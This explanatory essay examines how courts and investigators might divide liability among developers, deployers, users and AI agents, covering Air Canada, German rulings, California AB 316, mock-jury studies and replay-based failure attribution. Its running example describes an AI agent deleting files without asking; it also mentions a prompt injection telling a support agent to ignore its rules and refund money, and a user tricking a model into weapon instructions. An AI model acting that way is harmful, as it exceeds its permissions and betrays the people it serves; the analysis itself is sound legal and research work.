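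If M is more like an employee, whoever put it to work pays for its share of the harm. Under the American Law Institute's rule on vicarious liability, an employer takes on the employee's entire share, so P would owe $60,000 in total. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), in which the jury assigned 19 percent of the fault to an employee and 45 percent to the employer. The court added the two, which put the employer at 64 percent, above the state's 60 percent threshold for joint liability.

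Georgia courts treat an employer and employee as a single wrongdoer. If a court counted P and M as one party before dividing the loss, P would split the $60,000 equally with D and the $30,000 equally with U, paying $45,000 in total. That is $15,000 less than P would pay if the court divided the loss first and then added M's share to P's.

The security researcher Bruce Schneier argues for the employee comparison in *AI and Liability* (2026). He points out that a company is liable for errors by the writers it hires, so excusing it when an AI makes the same errors would reward it for replacing people with software. This is a good reason not to excuse P, but a weaker reason to excuse D, because an employer usually has more control over its staff's training than P has over M's.

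If the model is only a tool, it bears no share of the blame. The court asks what the developer, the deployer and the user each did with it, and the original division of blame among the three stands.

### Air Canada and Google

Courts have mostly avoided choosing among these comparisons by treating a model's output as the company's own conduct. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother died. The airline's chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare later, but staff then refused to allow it. Moffatt claimed $880, and the airline replied that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure.

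The phrase "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" comes from the tribunal's summary of what Air Canada's position on its chatbot amounted to, as the passage in Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability* (2024) shows. Schneier, among others, reports it as the airline's own description of the chatbot.

In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*. The airline therefore paid for its own negligence, and the tribunal did not need to decide whether a chatbot resembles an employee. The lawyer Barry Sookman sees the decision as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024).

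German courts have reached similar results for text that an AI makes up. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich barred Google from repeating false claims that linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. The claims had appeared in AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with search results. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law normally holds a search engine liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich court held Google directly liable because it regarded the overview as Google's own content.

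PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) explains why the court denied Google that privilege. The overviews used their own words and structure, and they made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The first source they cited did not mention the publishers. The court also worried that the publishers would otherwise have no adequate remedy, since they could not sue websites that had never made the claims.

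Google argued that users know not to trust AI text blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a self-contained answer gives them no reason to check. German law strongly protects opinions, but the court gave less weight to Google's interest in publishing this one because an algorithm had produced it and it expressed nobody's beliefs.

Munich Regional Court I (2026) denied part of the publishers' request. It charged Google 80 percent of the court fees and each publisher 10 percent. These percentages divide the cost of the lawsuit and would be a poor guide to anyone's share of the blame. In June, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal.

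Another German court barred a false statement that xAI's chatbot Grok had made about the campaign group Campact. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that it made no difference to the result that an AI had written the statement. The court thought users might trust Grok more than usual because Grok had said its statements were based on facts.

An appeal court in Hamm dealt with a defendant more like P. A chatbot had falsely told a clinic's patients that the clinic's two doctors were specialists in aesthetic surgery. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the court refused to treat the clinic's chatbot as a third party and held the doctors responsible, regardless of what data had gone into the chatbot. The ruling was not final as of June 2026, when the law firm CMS (2026) listed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice as open.

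The German cases were about stopping false statements, so the courts didn't have to divide a loss between a developer and a deployer. The cases support holding P responsible to the client for what M did, but they don't settle how much P could then recover from D.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 1, 2026, companies sued in California over harm caused by an AI system they "developed, modified, or used" may not argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 added this rule to the California Civil Code as Section 1714.46. The rule was mostly a precaution, as the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) reports no examples of such a defense succeeding and cites Air Canada as a company that tried it.

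In the office case, the statute stops D, P and U from leaving the client $30,000 short by arguing that M acted on its own. It does not determine which of them should cover that amount. Each may still present evidence about the comparative fault of any other "person or entity", so P can blame D, and D can blame U.

Defendants may also still argue about causation and foreseeability. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared the bill would exclude all evidence about the AI system, and a Senate amendment in September 2025 clarified that it would not. But this lets a developer make much the same excuse by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what its model did. D can't argue this about the recent files, because it knew about the overwriting. A developer whose model did something truly new might succeed, and the victim would then need to find someone else who was careless.

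### Can a model be negligent?

The employee comparison and M's own entries in the harm table both require deciding what a careful model would have done. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that there is often no sensible way to decide this.

Comparing a model's error rate with that of human professionals doesn't always show whether the model was negligent. If nearly all competent doctors already used the same model to diagnose an illness, their error rate would largely be the model's own, so the model would never count as negligent. For some jobs, such as running every system in a house, no human comparison exists. Comparing a model with other models requires deciding which ones to use and whether to include the software built around them.

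A human clerk is a fairly natural comparison for an office assistant, so M's baseline is easier to defend than most. Even then, the model's conduct can mislead us about who was careless. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user obtains instructions for a chemical weapon by convincing a model that the purpose is to defend against one. The model may have been as careful as a reasonable person, while its developer carelessly failed to monitor for suspicious requests.

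In another example, a user tells one chatbot things that suggest a risk of suicide, and a week later gets dangerous information from a second chatbot by the same developer. The second chatbot had no access to the earlier conversation, so it was not "negligent". If vicarious liability were the only rule, the developer would be better off running two models that share no information than running one. Ramakrishnan therefore wants courts to ask whether the developer acted reasonably, not whether the model did.

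Vicarious liability is also a poor fit once a model leaves its developer's control. If someone downloads a free model and runs it on their own computer, the model is no longer working for the developer in any ordinary sense, even if the developer never tested it.

### When a model does what would be a crime

Ramakrishnan finds intentional wrongs easier to attribute to a model than negligent ones. If a model hires a hitman while pursuing a goal, it has an intention in the sense that matters to the law, whether or not it is conscious.

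Existing rules may leave the victim without compensation. Suppose a user tells a model to keep an online business profitable, and the model defrauds a stranger. Because the loss is purely financial, even a developer that never tested its model for fraud might owe nothing in negligence. Ramakrishnan compares this to a stock trader's parrot that escapes and says clever-sounding things about the markets. The trader owes nothing to a listener who loses money, and current law would treat the developer similarly.

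Ramakrishnan proposes that developers have a duty to take care not to release models that act in ways that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did the same. One reason is that the developer made both the model and its tendencies, whereas an employer only hires a person. Many developers have also promised governments that they will guard against such behavior. In 2023, New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for carelessly supervising an employee who committed fraud, although the victim's loss was purely financial.

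Under a second proposal, if a model does something that would be seriously unlawful for a human, or that clearly violates people's legitimate expectations of safety, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could still find for the developer.

Deleting the client's records is not much like a crime, but overwriting recent files without asking might well violate a clear safety expectation. If so, the client could get its claim against D to a jury without seeing D's test results, and M's conduct would be evidence about D's care. If a court used M's conduct this way and also made D pay M's $30,000, it would be charging D twice for the same conduct.

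### Could a model pay, or deserve blame?

A legislature could make M a legal person, as companies are, and require D or P to give it a fund. The client could then collect M's $30,000 without proving which company had been careless. The fund could also pay when everyone took care and the client therefore has no claim in negligence.

The money would still come from D, P or their customers, so someone would have to decide how much each contributes to the fund, which raises the original question again. If the fund held only $20,000, someone would also have to pay the remaining $10,000. One model may serve thousands of businesses, so a single flaw could empty its fund in a day. D might also find it cheaper to let a poorly funded model take the blame than to fix it. The California Senate analysis quotes a similar warning from the legal scholar Michael Duffy that talk of personhood might let those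 who profit from AI avoid liability for its harms.

Compulsory insurance would bring most of the benefits of giving the model its own fund, without making the model a legal person. It would also keep the incentive to prevent harm with the developer, who can respond to a higher premium by retraining the model. A shrinking fund would give the model no such incentive, because the model doesn't need the money.

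M comes close to meeting Porter and colleagues' conditions for blame. It caused the deletion. Given the same instruction again, it might have asked first, so it could have done otherwise, at least in a weak sense. It could perhaps have predicted that somebody would miss the files.

M also fell short of what people expect from an assistant, but that isn't enough to make it blameworthy, since a faulty brake falls short of expectations too. It is harder to determine whether M can understand a duty and act because of it, which it might not be able to do even if it can form intentions. If blame requires feelings such as guilt, it also matters whether M has any experiences at all. A court can divide the $90,000 without answering these questions, because M can't pay whether or not it deserves blame.

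### Who people blame

When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb too much of the blame. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the impact to protect the people inside. Here the operator takes the impact, which protects the system's makers. The "liability sink" is the same idea applied to money.

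Nguyen and colleagues summarize experiments on blaming machines, which have given mixed results. In 2020, Awad and colleagues found that when a human and an automated driver shared a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less. A year later, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones across the situations tested. In a 2021 experiment by Stuart and Kneer, people assigned fairly similar blame to a human, a group and a robot. In 2023, Lima and colleagues found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

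None of this shows what happens to the machine's share once the law rules the machine out. Nguyen and colleagues tested that with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors through Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants. Each judged two of four invented cases, all with a loss of $100,000:

- Fake kidnapping: A fan posts imitations of an influencer's voice, one of them made with AI. A scammer uses one to trick the influencer's husband.
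- Weight-loss plan: A man with kidney disease ignores an AI system's warning to see a doctor and follows a friend's advice to fast.
- Leaked manuscript: An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces parts of it for strangers.
- Data loss: An AI system deletes a shop's records from a shared server without asking.

The data loss case is close to the office example. The shop's owner managed the server and had ignored two emails recommending backups. A neighbor who shared the server gave the AI system the password and asked it to fix a slow website, without mentioning the shop's data. The company behind the system could easily have added a confirmation step.

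Participants in the experiment first divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and divided the fault a last time while a calculator showed the amounts.

In the first phase, 69 of the 190 participants (36 percent) who passed the attention checks in both cases blamed the AI system at least once. They blamed it in 40 percent of answers about the manuscript and 37 percent of those about the data loss, but in only 16 percent for the kidnapping and 10 percent for the weight-loss plan, where the company had not contributed to the harm.

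One participant gave the AI system 65 percent of the fault for the data loss because it had deleted important data without checking with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave it 35 percent but added that the system could delete files only if the company allowed it to. The correlations between seeing a mind in everyday AI systems and blaming them were only about 0.1, and could have been zero.

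### Where the model's share goes

Three participants gave identical first answers about the manuscript, assigning 10 percent of the blame to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. Their second answers were very different.

| Second answer | Author (%) | Company (%) | User (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company takes over the AI system's whole share | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 |
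| Author and user gain, company loses | 25 | 30 | 45 |

Nguyen and colleagues say that blame "leaks" when it moves from the AI system to the victim or the user. They measure absolute leakage against a division in which the company takes on all the blame that leaves the AI system, and proportional leakage against one in which the shares of the company, the user and the victim grow at the same rate. The middle row has only absolute leakage, and the last row has both.

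Participants blamed the AI system in 97 answers. Blame leaked in absolute terms in 71 of these (73 percent): to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. It leaked in proportional terms in only 26 of 95 answers (27 percent), a total that excludes two answers that had given the AI system all the fault.

The 73 percent figure is alarming only to someone who already thinks the company should take over everything. In the office case, rescaling M's share gives $30,000, $45,000 and $15,000. That would count as absolute leakage to U, even though it is the ordinary Shapley division without M. The 27 percent figure is better evidence that victims and users end up with blame they would not otherwise get. But the experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI system as an option both times, so some of those 26 answers may reflect people changing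 their minds.

Elish's crumple zone fits the answers in which the user gained blame. It fits the 40 answers in which the victim gained blame less well, because none of the victims had been operating the AI system.

The participants were better at ranking parties than at treating similar parties alike. In the second phase, they gave a party with more duty or ability to prevent the harm at least as much fault as one with less in 84 percent of comparisons, compared with 58 percent if the shares were shuffled at random. They gave two parties with the same duty and ability shares within ten points of each other only 37 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent by chance. Jurors' percentages are therefore unlikely to satisfy the symmetry axiom, even roughly.

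### Do jurors adjust the numbers to help the victim?

In the final phase, two thirds of the participants learned a rule under which a small change in the percentage of fault can greatly change what the company owes. Some learned that the victim would recover nothing if the victim had any fault, or had 50 percent or more. Others learned that the company could owe the whole award if it had any fault, or had at least 51 percent. A juror who felt sorry for the victim could move a percentage across one of these thresholds.

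Their answers crossed the line in only 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned only rules without such jumps. Across all four rules, knowing the rule raised the chance of a final answer on the victim's side of the line by 3.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), but no single rule had a clear effect.

Participants whose answers crossed the 50 percent line never gave money as the reason. One raised the company's fault from 10 to 51 percent by assuming that the company had led the user to think the manuscript would be safe, which the case description didn't mention. Another lowered the victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent and gave the same reasons as before.

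The experiment can't rule out a larger effect for some rules. For the 51 percent rule, the confidence interval reaches almost 15 points. For the rule that any fault by the victim bars recovery, only 23 percent of the answers started in the range where Nguyen and colleagues expected jurors to be tempted.

### A proposal for joint liability

Nguyen and colleagues suggest making everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI jointly liable for an indivisible harm. They think jurors would be unlikely to find an innocent company at fault just to reach its money. They cite the precedents of Nevada and Oregon, which mostly use several liability but make exceptions for harm from toxic substances.

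Suppose jurors in the office case moved M's $30,000 share to U, and U had no money. Under several liability, the client would collect $50,000, instead of the $75,000 it would have collected if nobody had mentioned M. Under joint liability, it could collect the full $90,000 from P. But if jurors moved M's share to the client, the client could collect at most $60,000, even under joint liability. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that joint liability doesn't recover blame shifted to the victim, which was the only shift in 23 answers. They also accept that joint liability could be hard on small companies and slow innovation.

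Joint liability also does nothing if jurors find the company faultless, as seemed true of the participant who blamed the AI system for 65 percent of the data loss. A judge could deal with both problems more directly by telling jurors to count the model's conduct as the company's. No participant received that instruction, so it is unclear whether jurors would follow it. Judges would also need to adapt it when D and P are separate firms. In all four cases one company both developed and deployed the system, so the results don't show how jurors would divide M's share between D and P.

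The participants also differed from a real jury. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and they worked alone online from one-paragraph descriptions, without hearing lawyers or deliberating. Discussion might correct a juror who moves the model's share of blame to the victim, but a company's lawyers would have a strong incentive to encourage that juror. Nobody told the participants which parties could afford to pay. Courts often keep such evidence from juries too, but real jurors can usually guess that an AI company has more money than the person who typed the instruction.

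## Finding the cause in an AI agent's records

The entries in Table 1 were given. After a real accident, someone has to work out what the assistant would have deleted if D's model had asked first, or if U had named the right files. For most accidents this takes guesswork. But an investigator can rerun the office assistant with one thing changed, because it is an AI agent, a program that works through a task step by step using tools such as a file manager.

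For the deleted records, the investigator would restore a copy of the client's files from before the deletion and run the assistant once for each group of careless parties. The investigator would make D careful by swapping in a model that pauses for approval before overwriting files, P by switching on a confirmation step, and U by rewriting the instruction. The value of the files missing after each run is that group's entry in the harm table.

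### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies this idea to the individual steps of a run. In one example, a customer-support agent receives a message with instructions to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, pays out the money and writes a confirmation. The payment step only carries out a decision made one step earlier, so a developer who blamed that step would fix the wrong thing.

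The method works as follows:

1. Record everything the model could see at each step, what it did and what its tools returned. Score the outcome from 0 to 1.
2. Choose a step and keep all the earlier ones as they happened.
3. Change the chosen step. One can let the same model choose again, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history that the model sees, or switch to another model from that point on.
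4. Let the agent carry on to the end many times, and compare how often things go wrong with what happened in the original run.

Repetition averages out the model's randomness. This randomness persists even at the setting meant to remove it, because rounding differences depend on how many requests a server is handling. Shah therefore reports each effect with a confidence interval and measures how often a replay reproduces the recorded actions. Replays were exact when a model ran alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed.

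If the agent redoes a harmless early step and then carries on, it also redoes every later step, including the one that mattered, so the early step looks like a cause. To avoid this, Shah picks the latest step at which choosing again still makes a measurable difference, and calls it the point of commitment.

That rule can identify only one step, so Shah uses the Shapley value when several steps cause a failure together. Steps take the place of parties, and a group's entry is how often the run fails when its steps stay as recorded and the agent chooses all the others again.

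Shah tested this on an artificial run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published figures imply that each step goes wrong 30 percent of the time when redone. The run fails every time if both steps stay as recorded, 30 percent of the time if one does, and 9 percent of the time if neither does. Redoing both steps therefore lowers the failure rate by 91 percentage points, or 45.5 for each step when divided equally. Shah's estimates were 44 and 45, with about zero for an irrelevant third step. Redoing one step at a time would instead give 91 points to the first and 70 to the second, which add up to far more than 91.

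This is a good check of the arithmetic, but Shah validated the method only on artificial runs whose causes were known in advance. For apportionment, it matters more which change the investigator makes to the run. Letting the same model choose again compares the model with itself, so if D's model overwrites recent files every time, the outcome stays the same and the overwriting gets no blame. To measure D's carelessness, the investigator has to force a careful action or swap in a careful model.

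Averages over replays also need care, because a court is apportioning one particular loss, which may differ from the average. Suppose the replays show that D's model overwrites the recent files in only 80 percent of runs without a confirmation step, while U's wording always causes the loss of the old ones. The average loss with everyone careless is then $78,000, and the Shapley shares are $24,000 for D, $39,000 for P and $15,000 for U. But the client lost $90,000. Scaling up all three shares to match would charge U about $17,300, although the $12,000 difference comes entirely from the recent files. Scaling up only the portion of the shares that covers the recent files restores the original shares.

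### Faults outside the agent

Sometimes an agent goes wrong because other software has failed. An agent handling an online order may find no record of a payment because another system dropped the confirmation message. The agent closes the case, the customer never receives the goods they paid for, and the seller loses the value of the order plus a dispute fee.

*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) studied such losses in a simulated payment system that delays, duplicates, drops and reorders messages. The simulation can be repeated exactly, so Sharma could restore a single message and see what changed. He planted the cause of the loss in 545 episodes. When the cause was a message fault, he also added harmless faults to make the real one harder to find. The table shows how often four methods named the planted cause.

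| Method | One fault (169 episodes) | Two faults, both needed (126) | Two faults, either enough (70) | Agent at fault (180) | Replays per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary only the agent's steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70.5 |
| Repair one message at a time | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 8.4 |
| Find the smallest repair that removes the loss | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Joint Shapley | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 280.1 |

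The first method wrongly attributed $114,383.40 of loss to the agent when message faults had caused it. Sharma points out that this error was inevitable, because the method cannot vary messages and so cannot identify one as the cause. The dollar figure measures only how much loss was misattributed in these episodes because of that omission. Sharma built the method as a simplified stand-in for tools like Shah's, so its score does not apply to Causal Agent Replay itself.

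The agent was assigned the loss for the same reason that P was assigned D's share when D was left out of the harm table. If the office assistant had believed that the recent files were backed up because a storage company dropped a message, an investigator who varied only the model's steps would still blame D's model.

Repairing one message at a time can't identify the cause when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the harm, just as the but-for test fails for the two campfires. Faults interacted in 27.8 percent of the 320 episodes in which message faults cost money, meaning that the savings from repairing each message separately did not add up to the savings from repairing them all.

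Joint Shapley splits the loss into three parts: what repairing every message would have saved, what a better program would then have saved, and what even the best available program would have lost. It divides only the first part among the messages. In one episode, a $24.99 order led to a loss of $28.00. Only two of the seven message faults mattered, and repairing either one would have prevented the loss, so Joint Shapley assigned $14.00 to each. Under the method that varied only the agent's steps, the agent should have shipped the goods at the start, when it had no evidence of payment.

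The first part can also be negative. One program shipped goods at the first sign of payment. Faults sometimes made it miss a message that would have led it to ship by mistake, and this reduced its losses overall.

The smallest repair takes much less work to find and is all an engineer needs, but it is a poor basis for deciding who pays. In the $28.00 episode, repairing one of the two messages is enough, so whoever was responsible for the other would pay nothing. In Table 1, the smallest repair is P's confirmation step, so P would pay for everything.

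Sharma tested fixed programs rather than language models, so every replay was exact. It is unclear how well the results apply to agents that behave differently from one run to the next. A generator produced all the faults, so the 27.8 percent figure is not an estimate of how often faults interact in real payment systems. Once a method can vary messages, Sharma's way of splitting the loss between agent and messages is exact by construction. The perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the approach would work on accidents with incomplete records.

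### Reading the log without a replay

Replay needs a working copy of the system. Many automated methods instead search the log for the step that went wrong. The usual test of these methods is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Experts marked the decisive step in each run, the earliest one whose correction would have led to success. The best of the methods first tested on it found that step about 14 percent of the time.

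Newer methods do much better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces information backwards from the failure, shortlists up to four steps, and uses a language model to judge whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks whether each agent correctly used the information it received. In one of its examples, a program correctly names two towns, the next agent misreads one, and later agents repeat the mistake. Only the agent that misread the result introduced the error.

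| Decisive step found (%) | Hand-built agent teams (58 runs) | Automatically built teams (126 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.2 | 19.1 |
| Step-by-step reading, 2025 | 6.9 | 17.8 |
| Liao and colleagues, October 2026 | 32.8 | 50.0 |
| Guo and colleagues, October 2026 | 31.0 | 54.0 |

Overall, the two newer methods find the decisive step in a little under half of the runs. Liao and colleagues tested their method with four language models, and GPT-4o, from 2024, did better than three newer open-weight models. Published scores also depend on who runs the test. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* that their method scores 52.0 percent on the automatically built teams, while Liao and colleagues report 45.6 percent for the same method.

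Identifying the responsible agent is easier than identifying the exact step. Liao and colleagues' method identified the agent in 74 percent of the hand-built runs and 67 percent of the others. If each agent belongs to a different company, a court may care more about which agent was responsible than about the exact step.

Accuracy is much higher on planted errors than on natural ones, so reported figures can be misleading. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting one error. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step in 90.9 percent of the planted failures it tested, but in only 27.1 percent of a set of natural ones. On planted failures from agent systems absent from its training data, its method scored 49.0 percent, slightly below the 49.4 percent that always choosing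 the last step would have scored. An expert who told a court that such a tool was 91 percent accurate would be giving the wrong figure for almost any real accident.

An AI investigator may also be biased. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) tested whether AI judges could tell if a programming task failed because of the agent or because the task itself was defective. The best judge, which could run the code, came close to human agreement. Weaker models tended to blame the task too often and invented plausible defenses of the agent.

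In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) raise the more basic objection that reading a log cannot distinguish a step that caused a failure from one that accompanied it. They would accept a claim about a cause only if someone had tested it by replay, or had checked the method that produced it against replays. That seems too strict for an obvious error, such as a command that names the wrong folder, but right for a disputed one.

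### Why benchmarks blame different agents

Some of the errors counted against these methods are disagreements about which step is at fault. Who&When blames the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead blames the step at which failure became inevitable, taking into account each agent's assigned role. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, the paper blames the fact-checking agent.

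This resembles the old legal doctrine of last clear chance, which allowed a careless victim to recover damages if the defendant had the last opportunity to avoid the accident. Shah's point of commitment is similar, since it is the last step at which a different choice could have helped.

For the $60,000 of recent files, the first rule points to D, whose flaw came first, and the second points to P, whose confirmation step was the last safeguard. Under the Shapley value, each owes $30,000. Both benchmarks require a single step as the answer because they are built for debugging, where a developer wants to know what to fix first. A court that copied either rule would excuse a party whose care would also have prevented the loss.

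Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that there can be several right answers about which step caused a failure. They asked three experts to mark every faulty step in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2 percent were marked by all three, and 56.1 percent were marked by just one. The experts disagreed partly because they favored different strategies. For example, an expert who thinks an agent should have searched the web first will consider an attempt to write code a mistake, while another will consider it reasonable.

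In and colleagues are partly right that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. But their experts could mark any number of steps, which leaves more room for disagreement than choosing one decisive step. Chen and colleagues found moderate to substantial agreement when annotators chose a single step. Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyMAS*, allow several agents to be responsible for one failure, which fits apportionment better. Even so, a list of responsible agents does not show how much each one contributed to the loss.

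Replay can't settle disputes about strategy either. It can show that a web search would have prevented the loss, but whether a careful agent would have searched depends on the baseline.

### How many runs it takes

A harm table for *n* causes has 2<sup>*n*</sup> groups. Three causes make 8 groups, ten make 1,024 and twenty make more than a million. If each group needs 100 runs to average out the randomness, twenty causes would need over 100 million runs.

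A court can avoid most of this work by grouping causes by party. The assistant's log may contain hundreds of steps, but dividing the loss among D, P and U requires testing only eight combinations of parties, or 800 runs at 100 runs each. The number of runs becomes a problem when there are many defendants, or when one party's share has to be divided among many components.

The usual remedy is to average over a random sample of the possible orders instead of all of them. With twenty causes and 200 orders, this takes about 4,000 group tests instead of a million. Halving the error takes four times as many orders. When Sharma compared sampled Shapley values with exact ones, the two differed by less than 2 percent.

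Shah reduces the error by pairing each random order with its reverse. In Table 1, under the order D, P, U, D owes nothing, P owes $60,000 and U owes $30,000. Under the reverse order, D owes $60,000, P owes $30,000 and U owes nothing. The averages are $30,000, $45,000 and $15,000, which are the exact Shapley shares. They are exact because each part of the loss needed two careless parties, and each of those two comes after the other in one of the orders. In Table 3, where the loss needed all three parties, the same pair would give averages of $45,000 each for D and U and nothing for P, so one pair is not enough.

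Shah also retests a group each time it comes up. Reusing an earlier result would require fewer runs, but it would hide the randomness in that result and make the shares look more certain than they are.

### What a court would need

The first requirement is a complete log. Chen and colleagues gave an AI investigator only what the agents had written, and it found the decisive step in about 17 percent of failures. When it also had the instructions and other information each agent had received, it found the step in 30 percent. Letting it rerun the system raised this to 33 percent, so better records helped more than replay. Chen and colleagues also estimate that developers cannot reliably identify the cause in at least 21 percent of the Who&When cases from the agents' outputs alone.

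In the office case, the log should therefore include P's hidden instructions to the model, all the model's input at each step, the results its tools returned, its settings and its exact version. The investigator also needs a copy of the files from before the deletion. P probably holds most of this. If P kept only the conversation with U, it may be impossible to tell whether the model failed to follow an instruction to ask before deleting files or never received one.

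The second requirement is access to the model. D may have updated or retired it long before trial, and replaying the accident on a newer version would test a different model's conduct. D should keep the old version once it learns of a claim. If D does not want to hand it over, an independent expert could run the tests on D's servers. A party should not gain by losing or withholding such evidence. One way to prevent that is the EU's rule that presumes a defect when a firm refuses disclosure.

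The third requirement is a replay that matches the original run, and this is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp froze a test system at 24 points and later restored five copies from each snapshot. The system used a fixed program instead of a language model, and its tools failed at random. The five copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20 percent of the time. They differed because the snapshots had not recorded how far the program had got through its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that position, the copies matched the original run at all 24 points.

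Experts for D and P could therefore get identical results from the same snapshot and both be wrong. Before changing anything, they should replay the accident as it happened and compare the result with the original log. Hosted models often cannot reproduce a run exactly, but the experts could at least show that unchanged replays give results similar to the original system's, within a margin set in advance. Such a match would support claims about what the assistant usually does, but only weaker claims about what it would have done on the day of the accident. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that no measured match of the kind they call for had been reported for any of the replay methods they examined, including Shah's.

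Before seeing any results, D and P should also agree on the changes, including how careful the replacement model should be, as well as the number of runs and how to value a lost file. The replays must use copies of the files and simulated versions of any outside services, so that a repeat of the accident doesn't delete anything real.

Some entries in the table depend on what a person would have done, which no log can supply. A replay can show that a confirmation prompt would have appeared before the deletion, but not whether U would have read it. The court would need other evidence for that, such as how often U had approved earlier prompts within a second of seeing them.

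## How blame was divided in real incidents

On March 18, 2018, a car that Uber was using to test automated driving hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over when necessary, was looking down. Investigators found that Vasquez had been streaming a television show on a phone.

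### Uber's test car

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never predicted her path correctly. Uber had not designed the software to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, cut the crew from two operators to one, and rarely checked what its operators were doing.

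The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Herzberg's crossing where she did while impaired, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. This ranking makes the operator look like much the biggest cause. The NTSB's own evidence about what would have happened otherwise points to a more even division:

| Careless parties, with Herzberg crossing as she did | Likely result |
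|---|---|
| Uber only | An attentive operator probably avoids the crash or softens it |
| Vasquez only | Volvo's braking avoids the crash in 17 of 20 simulations and slows the car to under 10 mph in the other three |
| Uber and Vasquez | Herzberg dies |

If we ignore the low-speed impacts, the death required carelessness by both Uber and Vasquez, so the Shapley value would give them half each. If Herzberg's crossing also counts as careless, each of the three would get a third. Giving Vasquez a larger share than Uber requires arguing that she was more at fault for watching a phone than Uber was for switching off automatic emergency braking and leaving one person to watch the road, and that argument could go either way.

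Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, for an undisclosed sum. How the money was divided between Uber and Vasquez would have mattered little to the family, because an employer usually owes its employee's share too. Criminal blame doesn't pass to the employer in the same way. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

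Uber said it regretted the crash and had changed its testing program. The company paid the family, but only Vasquez, the safety driver, was convicted of a crime. The case is often cited as an example of the moral crumple zone, although Vasquez's inattention was serious.

The NTSB's job is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Federal law keeps its conclusions about probable cause out of damages cases, so its ranking could not have settled a lawsuit.

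### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury did assign percentages of blame for a crash a year later. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside. Benavides Leon was killed and Angulo was badly injured.

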